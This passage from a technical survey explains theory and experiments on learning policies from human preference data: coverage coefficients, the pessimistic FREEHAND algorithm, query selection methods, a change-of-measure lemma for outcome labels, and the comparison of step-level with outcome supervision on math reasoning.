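Ye and colleagues also prove that a looser condition is enough. The data need to cover π* against only one opponent, provided that, under the pessimistic estimate, π* does nearly as badly against that opponent as against the worst one. This doesn't help in the example, because the pessimistic estimate gives A a win rate of 0 against C and at least 50 percent against any opponent that the data cover. The condition is more useful when the uncovered responses are already weak under all the remaining candidates.

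### Why Ye and colleagues turned to online data

Ye and colleagues doubt that fixed data can meet even these conditions for language models, because small differences in the choice of tokens multiply over a long response. They cite an earlier training run in which responses were, on average, more than e²⁵ (over 70 billion) times as probable under the new policy as under the starting model. They also measured a Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average logarithm of this kind of ratio) of 456 between a 7-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, which would supply the data, and a 2-billion-parameter version, which would learn from it.

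These figures make poor coverage plausible, but they don't measure C, which compares the errors of preference functions rather than the probabilities of texts. If the candidate functions treat differently worded responses as alike, C can be modest even when the probability ratios are enormous.

The online method trains two policies. The main policy is the minimax winner for the current estimate P̂. The second is trained to find responses whose comparison with the main policy's responses is most uncertain, so that new labels fill gaps in coverage. In practice, Ye and colleagues replaced this search with a simpler tournament between four responses sampled from the main policy, and used the winner as the second policy's response.

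Ye and colleagues ran three rounds of their online method on a 7-billion-parameter model, using another language model as the judge. That judge preferred the resulting model to the best model trained on fixed data in 78 percent of comparisons. In a separate test, GPT-4 preferred the new model's responses to a reference model's 17.7 percent of the time, compared with 9.4 percent for the fixed-data model. The experiment supports collecting new comparisons, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of dropping the reward, because it didn't include an online method that used one. They also didn't test the pessimistic algorithm.

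They offer separate evidence for general preference models. Using the same starting language model and data, they trained one network to score single responses and another to read two responses together and predict the winner. On reasoning questions, the paired network picked the better response 81 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the scoring network. With a larger starting model, the figures were 95 and 88 percent. The two networks were about equally accurate on chat and safety questions. Cycles may not explain the gap, because a network that reads two solutions side by side can also check one against the other.

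## Pessimism under trajectory coverage in FREEHAND

When a score does explain people's preferences, a fixed dataset only has to show how good the best policy's trajectories are. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) builds the FREEHAND algorithm on this idea and bounds the number of comparisons it needs. The score can be any function of the whole trajectory, so the guarantee covers history-dependent rewards as well as sums of per-step rewards. The paper also proves that good coverage of single state-action pairs isn't always enough, even when the true reward is a sum.

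### The algorithm

The dataset holds N pairs of trajectories. One trajectory in each pair comes from a distribution μ₀ and the other from a distribution μ₁, which may be the same, and a person picks the better one. Assume for now that the learner knows the transition probabilities. FREEHAND has three steps:

1. Find the reward r̂ that makes the recorded choices most probable.
2. Keep every candidate reward that explains the choices nearly as well, meaning that its log-likelihood is within a margin ζ of r̂'s.
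3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable remaining reward, measured against a fixed reference distribution of trajectories, μ_ref.

As a formula, the last step is

π̂ = the policy π that maximises the minimum of [J_r(π) − average of r(τ) over μ_ref] over all rewards r in the set

Suppose people compare the same two trajectories 100 times and prefer one of them 73 times. The best-fitting reward gap between them is about 1. With ζ at 2, the set contains every reward with a gap between about 0.56 and 1.46. After 10,000 comparisons with the same win rate, only gaps between about 0.95 and 1.04 remain.

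### Why the reference is necessary

Comparisons show how far apart two trajectories' rewards are, but not how high either one is. Without a reference, the search for the least favourable reward can exploit this. Suppose people have compared only trajectories X and Y, and two candidate rewards remain:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Candidate 2 | 10 | 9 | 2 |

Both candidates put X ahead of Y by 1, so they fit the data equally well. The lowest rewards across the two candidates are 1 for X, 0 for Y and 2 for Z. The rule would therefore choose Z, which nobody has judged. If candidate 2 is correct, Z's reward is 8 lower than X's.

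Subtracting the reward of Y under each candidate makes X worth 1 under both, while Z is worth 2 under candidate 1 and −7 under candidate 2. The lowest values are 1 for X, 0 for Y and −7 for Z, so the rule selects X.

Zhan and colleagues recommend μ₁ as the reference. A policy that reproduces μ₁ scores 0 under every reward, so the chosen policy must score at least 0. If the true reward is in the set, the chosen policy is at least as good, on average, as the recorded behaviour in μ₁. In practice, the learner can average over the recorded trajectories instead of the exact distribution, which adds a small error.

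### The guarantee

The main theorem assumes that the true reward r* is among the candidates and that every candidate gives each trajectory a reward between 0 and r_max. For any target policy π_tar and a suitable ζ, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π_tar) − J(π̂) ≤ C_r · κ · √( c · ln(𝒩/δ) / N )

Here c is a universal constant, whose value Zhan and colleagues don't give, and 𝒩 measures the size of the candidate class. For a finite class, 𝒩 is at most the number of candidates. For a reward with d adjustable weights, ln 𝒩 grows roughly in proportion to d.

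The factor κ is 1 divided by the link function's smallest slope for gaps between −r_max and r_max. The required N grows with κ², as in Wang and colleagues' bound. With the logistic curve, κ is about 5 when r_max is 1 and about 22,000 when r_max is 10. κ is a worst-case factor because it depends on the largest possible gap, even if most recorded pairs are close.

The coverage coefficient C_r depends on the error that a candidate r makes about the gap between two trajectories:

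e_r(τ⁰, τ¹) = [r*(τ⁰) − r*(τ¹)] − [r(τ⁰) − r(τ¹)]

C_r is the largest value, over all candidates r, of

(average of e_r when τ⁰ comes from π_tar and τ¹ from μ_ref) / √(average of e_r² on the data's pairs)

or 0 if that is negative. It measures how badly a reward that fits the recorded gaps could misjudge the target policy.

In the proof, with high probability, the true reward stays in the set and every reward in it predicts the win rates on the data with a mean squared error of order ln(𝒩/δ)/N. Dividing by the slope of the link function turns errors in win rates into errors in gaps, which introduces κ. Multiplying by C_r turns the error on the data into an error on π_tar. As with other pessimistic methods, the data needn't cover the chosen policy π̂, because its score can't exceed its true lead over the reference.

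### Why the coefficient can be far below C_traj

If μ_ref is μ₁, then C_r² is at most C_traj, measured against μ₀. Whether it comes close depends on the candidates.

In the earlier task with 10 independent steps, the behaviour policy picks the right action half the time and the target always picks it, so C_traj is 1,024. If every function of the trajectory is a candidate reward, C_r² is about 512, because a candidate can match the true reward on every trajectory except the perfect run, and only about one recorded pair in 512 compares a perfect run with something else.

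If the reward is instead a sum over steps, with an unknown weight for the right action at each step, C_r² falls to 5. This is because half of all pairs differ at any given step, and each of those pairs provides evidence about that step's weight. With 30 steps, C_r² is 15, while C_traj exceeds one billion.

This sum is a linear reward, the case that Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, had already analysed. Each trajectory has a vector of known features φ(τ), and its reward is a weighted sum of them. The coefficient becomes

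C_lin = √( vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v )

where v is the target's average features minus the reference's, and Σ is the average of (φ(τ⁰) − φ(τ¹))(φ(τ⁰) − φ(τ¹))ᵀ over the recorded pairs. In the 10-step task, each feature is 1 if the action at that step is right. The target's average is 1 and the data's is 1/2, so every entry of v is 1/2. Two recorded trajectories differ at a step half the time, and the steps are independent, so Σ has 1/2 along its diagonal and 0 elsewhere. C_lin² is therefore 10 × (1/2)² / (1/2) = 5.

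Zhan and colleagues prove that their coefficient, with its denominator averaged over the recorded pairs, never exceeds C_lin. Their theorem recovers the earlier linear result up to logarithmic factors.

Zhu and colleagues also show that pessimism is necessary here. The maximum-likelihood weights converge only in the directions in which the recorded pairs differ. For any number of comparisons above one, there are problems in which the policy that maximises the fitted reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1. In the same setting, the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks as √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons.

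The low coefficient requires a stronger assumption. If the judge gives a bonus for a perfect run of 10 right actions, no sum of per-step weights can express it, and the theorem no longer applies. This mistake would be hard to detect from the data because so few pairs contain a perfect run. For language models, Zhu and colleagues suggest using a pretrained network with its last layer removed as the features. Their analysis keeps those features fixed, but developers often train them further along with the reward.

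### Two rewards that the data cannot separate

Can good coverage of state-action pairs replace coverage of trajectories? Zhan and colleagues prove that it can't in general, and two steps are enough to show why. There is one state and two actions, a and b. Half the recorded trajectories are (a, b) and half are (b, a). One candidate reward pays 1 for each a, and the other pays 1 for each b:

| Trajectory | Share of the data | Return if a pays | Return if b pays |
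|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| (b, a) | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| (a, a) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (b, b) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Every recorded trajectory has a return of 1 under both rewards. A Bradley–Terry judge therefore picks between trajectories at random whichever reward is the true one, and no number of comparisons can tell the two rewards apart. Yet the best policy for one reward earns 0 under the other.

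For any policy, the returns under the two rewards add up to 2, while the best possible returns add up to 4. The two losses therefore add up to 2, so at least one is 1 or more, and no method can guarantee a loss below 1. FREEHAND keeps both rewards and scores (a, a) and (b, b) at −1 each and the recorded trajectories at 0. It can choose (a, b), which loses exactly 1 whichever reward is true.

C_sa is only 2 here, because each action makes up half the data at each step. C_traj is infinite, and so is C_r when the target is (a, a). If the data recorded the reward of each step, one trajectory would settle the question, so the difficulty comes entirely from labelling whole trajectories. Ren and Xie prove that C_sa can suffice for trajectory-level labels, so their assumptions must exclude data like these.

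Another lower bound shows that learning can require many comparisons even when C_traj is finite. Suppose a reward on whole trajectories gives "always b" a value of 1/2 and "always a" a value slightly above or below that. The data contain only these two trajectories, and 1 percent of the data is "always a", so C_traj is 100. Only about 2 percent of random pairs contain both trajectories, and the rest contain two copies of the same one. The number of comparisons needed to learn which is better therefore grows in proportion to C_traj. FREEHAND's guarantee nearly matches this bound in its dependence on C_traj and N, but the bound doesn't show whether the factor κ² is also unavoidable.

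Transition probabilities are easier to learn than rewards, because every recorded step shows which state came next. When these probabilities are unknown, Zhan and colleagues fit them by maximum likelihood, keep a second set of candidates for plausible transition models, and choose the policy that does best under the least favourable combination of reward and transitions. This adds to the bound a term that depends on state-action coverage, even if the reward depends on the whole trajectory. The term is unnecessary for text generation, because adding a token to a text has a known result.

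### Comparing actions instead

Zhan and colleagues also analyse a different question for the judge: which of two actions is better in the same state? They assume that the true reward is a sum of per-step rewards and that the judge prefers action a₁ to a₀ with probability

Φ( Q*(s, a₁) − Q*(s, a₀) )

where Φ is the link function. The difference in Q* equals the difference in A*, so this is the regret model applied to single actions. The algorithm fits A* by maximum likelihood at each step and takes the action with the highest fitted value. It uses no confidence set and no search for a worst case.

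In the two-step example, a judge who compares a with b at either step picks a 73 percent of the time if a is the rewarded action and 27 percent of the time if b is. These comparisons quickly distinguish the two rewards, which the trajectory dataset could never do.

The required coverage is also weaker. The data must reach the states that the best policy visits, one of the two compared actions must often be the best one, and the other must come from a distribution that includes every action. Whoever designs the comparisons can meet the last condition by drawing alternatives at random. The bound on this coefficient is 2 in the two-step example.

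The guarantee relies on a margin condition instead of pessimism. For every α > 0, every step and every alternative action, the probability that the best policy visits a state where that action is worse than the best action by more than 0 but less than α must be at most (α/α₀)^β. Near-ties are dangerous because a small error in the fit can select the wrong action. That action may reduce the expected return only slightly if all later actions are optimal, but it can lead to a state that the data don't cover, where the learned policy may choose badly.

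The loss shrinks as N to the power −β/(β + 2). When β = 2, this is the usual 1/√N rate. If there are no near-ties, β is infinite and the rate is 1/N, so halving the loss takes twice the data instead of the four times needed when β = 2.

The factor κ also shrinks, because it now depends on the largest advantage rather than the largest return. In a task with 10 independent steps that each give a reward of up to 1, a wrong action lowers the return by at most 1, so κ is about 5 instead of 22,000.

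These benefits depend on the same demanding assumption as Knox and colleagues' regret model, that the judge can recognise the best play.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

Coverage depends partly on which questions people answer. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) considered a fixed set of unlabelled trajectories and a judge who can be asked a limited number of questions. The learner can't act in the real environment, but it can choose which pairs of trajectories the judge compares.

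One option is to draw the pairs at random from the recorded trajectories. Another is to pick the recorded pair for which the remaining candidate rewards disagree most about the probability of winning. Pace and colleagues bound the loss due to errors in the reward by

2 · α · κ · C_R · √( c · ln(𝒩/δ) / N_p )

where N_p is the number of questions. The factor α is 1 for random pairs and at most 1 for uncertain pairs, although the theorem doesn't say how far below 1 it falls. C_R compares the average disagreement about the best policy's trajectories with the average disagreement about recorded pairs, so it is not interchangeable with FREEHAND's C_r. Neither way of choosing helps in the two-step example, because every recorded trajectory returns 1.

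Their own method, Sim-OPRL, asks about simulated trajectories instead:

1. Learn a model of the transitions from the recorded trajectories.
2. For each reward that still fits the answers, find the best policy in a pessimistic version of that model.
3. Among these policies, find the two whose trajectories are hardest to rank with the information so far.
4. Simulate a trajectory from each and ask the judge to compare them.

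In the two-step example, the candidate policies produce (a, a) and (b, b). The gap between them is 2, so the judge answers correctly 88 percent of the time, and the majority of five answers is correct nearly 99 percent of the time. The recorded state-action pairs are enough to construct these trajectories, which were missing from the data, so the judge can compare them.

Pace and colleagues state a bound for Sim-OPRL without C_R, so the only coverage term left is the one for transitions. Their proof has a gap. They show that each remaining reward has a small average error on the chosen pairs, then conclude that the largest disagreement on each pair is also small on average. Suppose there are 100 pairs and 100 candidate rewards, and each candidate is wrong by 0.5 on a different pair and correct on the rest. Every candidate has an average error of 0.005, yet the largest disagreement is at least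 0.5 on every pair. The conclusion needs a further restriction on the class of rewards.

The experiments are therefore better evidence. The table gives the number of comparisons needed to come within 20 points of the best return, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Task | Random recorded pairs | Uncertain recorded pairs | Simulated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star (five states) | 32 | 30 | 4 |
| Grid navigation | 105 | 66 | 49 |
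| Four-room maze | 92 | 53 | 41 |
| Running robot, random data | 108 | 71 | 50 |
| Sepsis treatment simulator | Not reached | 642 | 225 |

The Star task is designed to show the weakness of recorded pairs. Every recorded trajectory passes through a state with a negative reward, so the penalty mostly cancels in comparisons. A simulated trajectory can avoid that state, which makes the penalty visible.

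Better recordings also reduced the number of comparisons Sim-OPRL needed on the running robot, from 50 with recordings from a random policy to 30 with recordings from a mixture of medium and expert policies. On the Star task, however, recordings from a perfect policy made learning harder because the trajectories were too similar to each other.

A program answered all the questions using the true reward, so the experiments don't show how well people can judge simulated trajectories. A poor model might produce trajectories that look strange or couldn't happen.

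Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, choose pairs from the recorded trajectories but focus on disagreements that affect the policy. They fit several rewards, estimate a value function for each, and ask about the pair whose estimated difference in value varies most between two of the value functions. They report strong results on simulated manipulation tasks with as few as 10 questions. Their analysis assumes a finite Eluder dimension, which limits how many times functions that agree on all earlier examples can still differ on a new one. Pace and colleagues' proof lacks a restriction of this kind. The method still can't solve the two-step example, because it never asks about an unrecorded trajectory.

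### Computing the worst case

FREEHAND's final step is computationally hard in general. The least favourable reward depends on the policy, so the learner must search for it again whenever the policy changes. The policies and rewards being searched over may both be neural networks.

Linear rewards make the inner search easy. Zhu and colleagues use an ellipsoid around the fitted weights θ̂ as the confidence set, and the lowest value of a linear function on an ellipsoid has a simple formula. A policy's score is

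θ̂ · v − ρ · √( vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v )

where ρ is the ellipsoid's radius and v is now that policy's average features minus the reference's. In the 10-step task, the policy that always acts correctly pays a penalty of √5 · ρ, or about 2.24ρ, and a policy that copies the data pays nothing.

For neural networks, Zhan and colleagues propose replacing the strict confidence set with a penalty. The reward network minimises

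J_r(π) − (average of r over μ_ref) − β · (log-likelihood of the recorded choices)

while the policy maximises the same quantity. The two take turns with small gradient steps. The policy learns to produce trajectories with high rewards, while the reward network lowers the rewards of those trajectories, raises the rewards of reference trajectories and tries to keep explaining the recorded choices. A large β keeps the reward close to the best fit, and a small one allows a harsher worst case. Zhan and colleagues didn't test this version, and their theorem doesn't guarantee that the alternating steps find the policy it describes.

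Pace and colleagues use an approximation that takes less computation. They train five reward networks and five transition models on different samples of the data. For each step, they average the reward networks' predictions and subtract a penalty proportional to the largest difference among those predictions, along with a similar penalty for the transition models. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises the result. In the Star task, a policy trained without these penalties performed worse.

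Yang and colleagues instead lower the discount factor at the steps where their value estimates vary most. This makes the estimates more pessimistic because the rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1. If future rewards were negative, discounting them more heavily would make a risky action look better.

Penalising each step separately loses some of FREEHAND's protection. In the two-step example, suppose the reward networks have learned both candidate rewards. Each action then has an average reward of 1/2 and a disagreement of 1, so with a penalty weight λ, every trajectory scores 1 − 2λ. The algorithm therefore ranks (a, b) and (a, a) equally, although (a, b) returns 1 under both candidates and (a, a) returns 2 under one and 0 under the other. FREEHAND ranks (a, b) higher because it applies each candidate to the whole trajectory before taking the worst case.

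## Change of trajectory measure and state-action coverage

In the two-step example where FREEHAND fails, no method can guarantee a good policy, even though the data cover every state-action pair well (C_sa is only 2). Jia and colleagues nevertheless prove that state-action coverage is enough to learn from whole-trajectory labels when the true reward is a sum over steps. The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about how the data were generated.

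### Filling in the missing rewards

Jia and colleagues begin with outcome labels, which here are exact returns between 0 and 1. Their procedure turns these records into ordinary reinforcement learning data:

1. Split the trajectories into two halves.
2. On the first half, fit a per-step reward r̂ by least squares. From a class of candidates, this picks the reward whose sums come closest to the recorded totals.
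3. In the second half, write r̂(s_h, a_h) next to every step, as if someone had recorded it.
4. Run any offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the result.

The estimated reward r̂ needs to predict the right return for policies that behave differently from the data, but it needn't be right at each step. For example, it might assign 0.4 and 0.2 to a trajectory whose true rewards are 0.1 and 0.5, since both pairs sum to 0.6.

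Write f(s, a) for the error r̂(s, a) − r*(s, a) at one step, where r* is the true reward, and f(τ) for the sum of these errors along a trajectory. The fit makes f(τ)² small on average over the recorded trajectories. For a new policy π, the obvious bound multiplies this average by C_traj. The change of trajectory measure lemma replaces that factor:

average of f(τ)² under π ≤ c · H³ · C_sa(π) · average of f(τ)² in the data

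The proof gives c = 7,425. In the earlier task with independent steps, where C_sa is 2 and C_traj is 2^H, the lemma's factor is smaller than C_traj only when H is at least 29. At H = 100, the lemma's factor is about 15 billion and C_traj is about 10³⁰.

The lemma's bound is very loose in this task. A direct calculation shows the average squared error can grow by a factor of at most H + 1, which is 11 for 10 steps and 101 for 100. But the lemma holds for every environment, and its factor grows only as a power of the horizon.

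### Why errors can't keep cancelling

It is surprising that C_sa is enough, because a small total error can hide large errors at single steps. If r̂ is too high by 1 early in a trajectory and too low by 1 later, the total is still right. A new policy might then combine those early steps with later steps that r̂ also overrates.

Suppose a robot enters a room by a left or right door and leaves by a second left or right door. The fitted reward is too high by 1 for each left door and too low by 1 for each right door, so the errors cancel whenever the robot enters on one side and leaves on the other. But if the behaviour policy depends only on the robot being in the room, its choice of exit can't depend on the entrance. If it picks each door half the time, a quarter of the recorded trajectories use two left doors, for a total error of 2, and another quarter use two right doors, for a total error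 of −2. The average squared error is 2, so with enough data, fitting would rule out this reward.

The general argument rests on the Markov property. If the behaviour policy chooses actions by looking only at the current state, then what happened before the state and what happens after it are independent, given the state. Their variances therefore add up:

variance of the total error at s = variance of the error before s + variance of the error after s

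All three variances are over the recorded trajectories that pass through s. If the total error is always close to zero, its variance is small, so both terms on the right must be small too. Trajectories therefore reach s with nearly the same accumulated error, Φ(s), whichever route they took. The error accumulated after s must then be close to −Φ(s).

Φ(s) itself can be large, but the error on a step from s to s′ must be about Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is potential-based shaping. Because Φ is zero at the start and at the end, these errors cancel along every trajectory, including those that only the new policy produces. The errors that can't be detected from the totals are the same ones that don't affect any policy's return.

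The formal proof has to allow for small deviations and for states that the data rarely reach. Given a tolerance η, let L be the share of recorded trajectories whose total error has magnitude at least η/3.

- Call a transition from s to s′ good if the accumulated error is nearly fixed at both states and the step's own error is within 3η of the difference between them. At any given step, at most a share 33L of the recorded trajectories make a bad transition.
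- Under the new policy, bad transitions are at most C_sa times as common, because the environment chooses the next state in the same way for both policies. Over all H steps, at most a share 33 · H · C_sa · L of the new policy's trajectories contain a bad one.
- If every transition is good, the accumulated errors cancel and leave at most 5η per step, or 5Hη in total.

Large errors are therefore at most 33 · H · C_sa times as common under the new policy, and the threshold for a large error rises by a factor of 15H, from η/3 to 5Hη. Squaring 15H gives 225H², and multiplying by 33 · H · C_sa gives the lemma's factor of 7,425 · H³ · C_sa. Two of the three powers of H come from small errors adding up along a trajectory, and the third comes from having H chances to meet a bad transition.

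The proof uses independence only for the recorded trajectories. The new policy may depend on the history, but the behaviour policy may not.

### What the guarantees require

For outcome labels, suppose the class contains |R| candidate rewards, including the true one, and the fit uses n trajectories. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies

|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≤ c · √( H³ · C_sa(π) · ln(|R|/δ) / n )

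Here c is a different constant from before. Least squares reduces the average squared error on the data to the order of ln(|R|/δ)/n, and the lemma converts this into a bound on the error under π.

The bound is too large to help in planning a dataset. With the constants from the proof, 10 steps, a C_sa of 2 and 1,000 candidates, predicting a policy's return to within 0.1 with 95 percent probability would take about 250 billion trajectories. The bound is useful for showing how the requirement grows. Jia and colleagues point out that even with a recorded reward at every step, any algorithm needs at least on the order of C_sa/ε² samples in the worst case to get within ε of the best return. Recording only each trajectory's total reward therefore multiplies the requirement by at most a power of H. They leave open whether the power in their bound is necessary.

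Joining the two trajectories of a pair into one of length 2H extends the lemma to preferences. The agent finishes the first trajectory, returns to the start and runs the second, whose rewards count with the opposite sign. The total reward of the joined trajectory is therefore the difference between the two returns, which determines a Bradley–Terry judge's answer. The lemma applies to the joined trajectory if both parts come independently from the same behaviour policy.

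Fit r̂ by maximum likelihood to n comparisons, and let V be the largest possible return. For any two policies π and π′, the average error in the predicted gap between their trajectories is at most

c · H^(3/2) · V · e^(2V) · √( max(C_sa(π), C_sa(π′)) · ln(|R|/δ) / n )

The factor V · e^(2V) can undo the improvement in coverage. The required number of comparisons grows with the square of this factor, so raising V from 1 to 2 multiplies the number by about 218. If each of 10 steps can earn up to 1, V is 10 and the factor is nearly 5 billion, even before squaring. So when returns grow with the length of the episode, the bound again depends exponentially on the horizon. It improves on trajectory coverage only if the total return stays within a fixed range as episodes get longer, as it does when the only reward is 1 for success at the end.

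Jia and colleagues call the exponential factor a fundamental feature of the Bradley–Terry model, but their only evidence is that other analyses also contain one. Wang and colleagues conjecture that it is avoidable in their setting. At least the 2 in the exponent looks unnecessary, because Zhan and colleagues convert win rates into return gaps while losing a factor of κ, which is about e^V for the logistic curve, and it seems possible to combine their step with the lemma.

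### From every policy to one

The error bound for r̂ is weak for policies that the data cover poorly, which causes trouble in the last step of the procedure.

Suppose the tea robot uses a tray in only one of 10,000 recorded trajectories, and r̂ overstates the reward for using the tray by 0.5. This raises the average squared error on the data by 0.000025. But the predicted return of a policy that always uses the tray is too high by 0.5, and the learning algorithm may select the policy for that reason. To rule this out, the guarantee requires C_sa to be bounded for every policy the algorithm might choose.

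The proof still needs the requirement even when the last step uses a pessimistic algorithm. Such an algorithm can allow for uncertainty about transitions or values, but it treats the filled-in rewards as recorded data, so it doesn't account for the error r̂ has already introduced.

The remedy is to keep the uncertainty about the reward until the policy is chosen. Jia and colleagues adapt ARMOR, a pessimistic algorithm from 2022, so that it can learn from total rewards. Each candidate is now a complete model of the task, with transition probabilities and per-step rewards. The algorithm gives each model the score

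(log-likelihood of the recorded transitions) − (sum of squared errors in the predicted totals)

It keeps every model whose score is close to the best and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return across those models. Unlike FREEHAND, it needs no reference, because outcome labels indicate the absolute level of a return.

If π* is the best policy and |M| is the number of models, the loss is at most of the order of

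√( H³ · C_sa(π*) · ln(|M|/δ) / n )

Only the coverage of π* appears. In the tray example, models with a low reward for the tray remain in the set, so the algorithm gives the tray policy a low score and does not favor it. This takes more computation, since the algorithm has to search over policies and models together. Jia and colleagues ran no experiments with either procedure.

They prove this single-policy result only for outcome labels, but a similar result for preferences seems to follow from combining the two papers. Suppose both trajectories in each pair come from one Markov policy, that policy also serves as FREEHAND's reference, and all candidate rewards are sums over steps. The lemma for joined trajectories then implies that FREEHAND's coefficient C_r is at most of the order of

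√( H³ · C_sa(π_tar) )

where π_tar is the target policy. FREEHAND would then need only state-action coverage of that one policy, with no change to the algorithm. Neither paper states this consequence.

### Why the two-step example is no counterexample

In the two-step example, the two candidate rewards differ by +1 for each a and −1 for each b. This difference sums to 0 on both recorded trajectories, (a, b) and (b, a), and to 2 on (a, a). The average squared error is 0 in the data and 4 for the policy that always chooses a, so no constant makes the lemma's inequality hold for these data.

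The lemma doesn't apply because no Markov policy could have produced these trajectories. There is only one state, yet the second action is always the opposite of the first. A Markov policy chooses each action based only on the state and the time step, so it can't make the second action depend on the first. In the example of the room with two doors, the robot always leaves on the side opposite the one it entered by.

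If the two actions are instead chosen independently, with the same frequencies at each step, C_sa is still 2, but each of the four possible trajectories makes up a quarter of the data. The average squared error only doubles, from 2 in the data to 4 for the policy that always chooses a. Returns differ by 1 in half of all random pairs of trajectories and by 2 in another eighth, so a modest number of comparisons shows which action has the higher reward.

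The proof by Zhan and colleagues uses the same device for longer episodes and for every value of C_sa above 1. In the state where the two rewards disagree, exactly one of the last two actions differs from the usual one. Their lower bound is correct for arbitrary collections of trajectories, but the proof doesn't cover data from a single Markov policy. Their other lower bound, where the number of comparisons grows with C_traj, uses a reward defined on whole trajectories, which the lemma excludes.

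This reconciliation is an inference from the two proofs. Jia and colleagues cite the FREEHAND paper but don't discuss its lower bound.

Adding the first action to the state would make the lemma hold, but it would not give a useful bound. The behaviour policy would become Markov because the state would record its first action when it chose the second. However, the data would contain no example of choosing *a* after *a*, so C_sa would be infinite for the policy that always chooses *a*.

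### Data pooled from several policies

The Markov assumption is easy to violate by accident. Suppose one robot always chooses a and then b, while another always chooses b and then a. Each follows a Markov policy, because the time step is part of the state. Pooling equal numbers of recordings from the two gives exactly the data of the lower bound. The pooled data violate the assumption because the first action reveals which robot is acting, and therefore what it will do next.

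Many offline datasets are mixtures of this kind. Some combine recordings from a mediocre and an expert policy, and others contain everything an agent did during training, as its policy changed. A human operator who plans a whole route in advance produces a similar dependence. In these cases, totals may not determine the return of a new policy even if the pooled data cover each state-action pair well.

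If one of the policies covers the target by itself, a weaker guarantee still holds, which depends on the share w of the trajectories that policy supplied. The average squared error over all the data is at least w times the average over that policy's trajectories, so the lemma holds with C_sa measured against that policy alone and divided by w. A share of 10 percent makes the factor 10 times as large. If the preferences compare randomly paired trajectories, only a share w² of the pairs come entirely from that policy, so the same 10 percent share can make the factor 100 times as large.

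Covering the first half of the target's behaviour with one policy and the second half with another doesn't work in general. Someone who can still influence the data collection could therefore add some trajectories from a single policy that randomises its actions independently at each step. This advice and the previous calculation both follow from the lemma, but Jia and colleagues don't state either of them.

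### When step labels did better

The theorem seems to conflict with a well-known experiment on mathematical reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared two ways of training a model to judge solutions written by a language model. The outcome-supervised model learned from whether each solution reached the correct final answer, while the process-supervised model learned from about 800,000 human labels on individual steps in 75,000 solutions.

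They used the models to choose among many solutions to the same problem. On 500 held-out problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, the process-supervised model picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent, well ahead of the outcome-supervised model. A second test used recent exams that the underlying language model, GPT-4, could not have seen. The table shows how often each method chose a correct answer from 100 attempts. Majority voting simply takes the most common answer:

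| Exam | Problems | Outcome labels | Step labels | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

On all three AP exams, the outcome-supervised model did worse than counting votes.

These two models had different training data. The step labels came mostly from solutions that looked convincing but were wrong, while the outcome-supervised model trained on a random sample of about 10 times as many solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore compared smaller models trained on identical sets of solutions, using the large process-supervised model in place of human labellers. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem.

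In the matched comparison, wrong labels explain only part of the gap between outcome-supervised models and those trained with step labels. Checking only the final answer labels some solutions as correct even though their reasoning is faulty. When the large model instead labeled each solution as a whole, which catches many of these cases, the outcome-supervised models improved noticeably but still fell short of those trained with step labels.

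Lightman and colleagues attribute their result to credit assignment. Most solutions to a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so learning that one more solution is wrong reveals little. Their step labels stop at the first mistake, so for a correct solution they carry the same information as an outcome label. For a wrong solution with 20 steps, the location of the first mistake adds at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, to the single bit from the outcome.

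### Is the gap a matter of algorithms?

Jia and colleagues suggest that any such gap probably reflects the limits of current algorithms, not a statistical disadvantage of outcome labels. The experiment does not rule this out. The outcome-supervised model learned to predict the solution's label after every token, and its prediction after the last token served as the score. A different method, such as fitting step rewards to totals, might have produced better results from the same labels.

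But the theorem provides little support for this suggestion in the case of language models. Once two texts differ, they never reach the same state again, so C_sa is essentially C_traj, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. The lemma's factor of H³ · C_sa is therefore worse than the obvious factor of C_traj.

The main problem in the experiment was probably learning an accurate judge from a limited number of labels, rather than poor coverage. Choosing the best of 100 samples makes any particular solution at most 100 times as likely as it was under the model that wrote the samples, so C_traj is at most 100 for problems like those in training. For learning the judge, the theorem allows a large gap, since H³ is 8,000 for a 20-step solution. The theorem also assumes that the label is a sum of rewards from a known class, and a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning may violate that assumption.

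Other evidence is mixed. Lightman and colleagues report that a 2022 study by Uesato and colleagues found similar final-answer error rates for the two kinds of label on grade-school mathematics, with less data for step labels. They suggest that the 2022 study used too few step labels for the advantage to appear, which fits the trend in their own matched comparison. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) runs no new test, but estimates from the *Let's Verify* results that step labels gave a gain of about 8 percent, and that achieving this gain otherwise would take about eight times as much training compute.

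Jia and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 language model that learned to reason directly from outcomes, and several methods that derive step labels from outcomes by completing a solution many times from each intermediate step. These successes show that outcome labels can work well. However, both approaches generate new solutions during training, so they don't show how well outcome labels work on fixed data.

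There is also no settled theory of when step labels help. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes a complete account as an open problem and aims to provide one for models that judge whole chains of reasoning.

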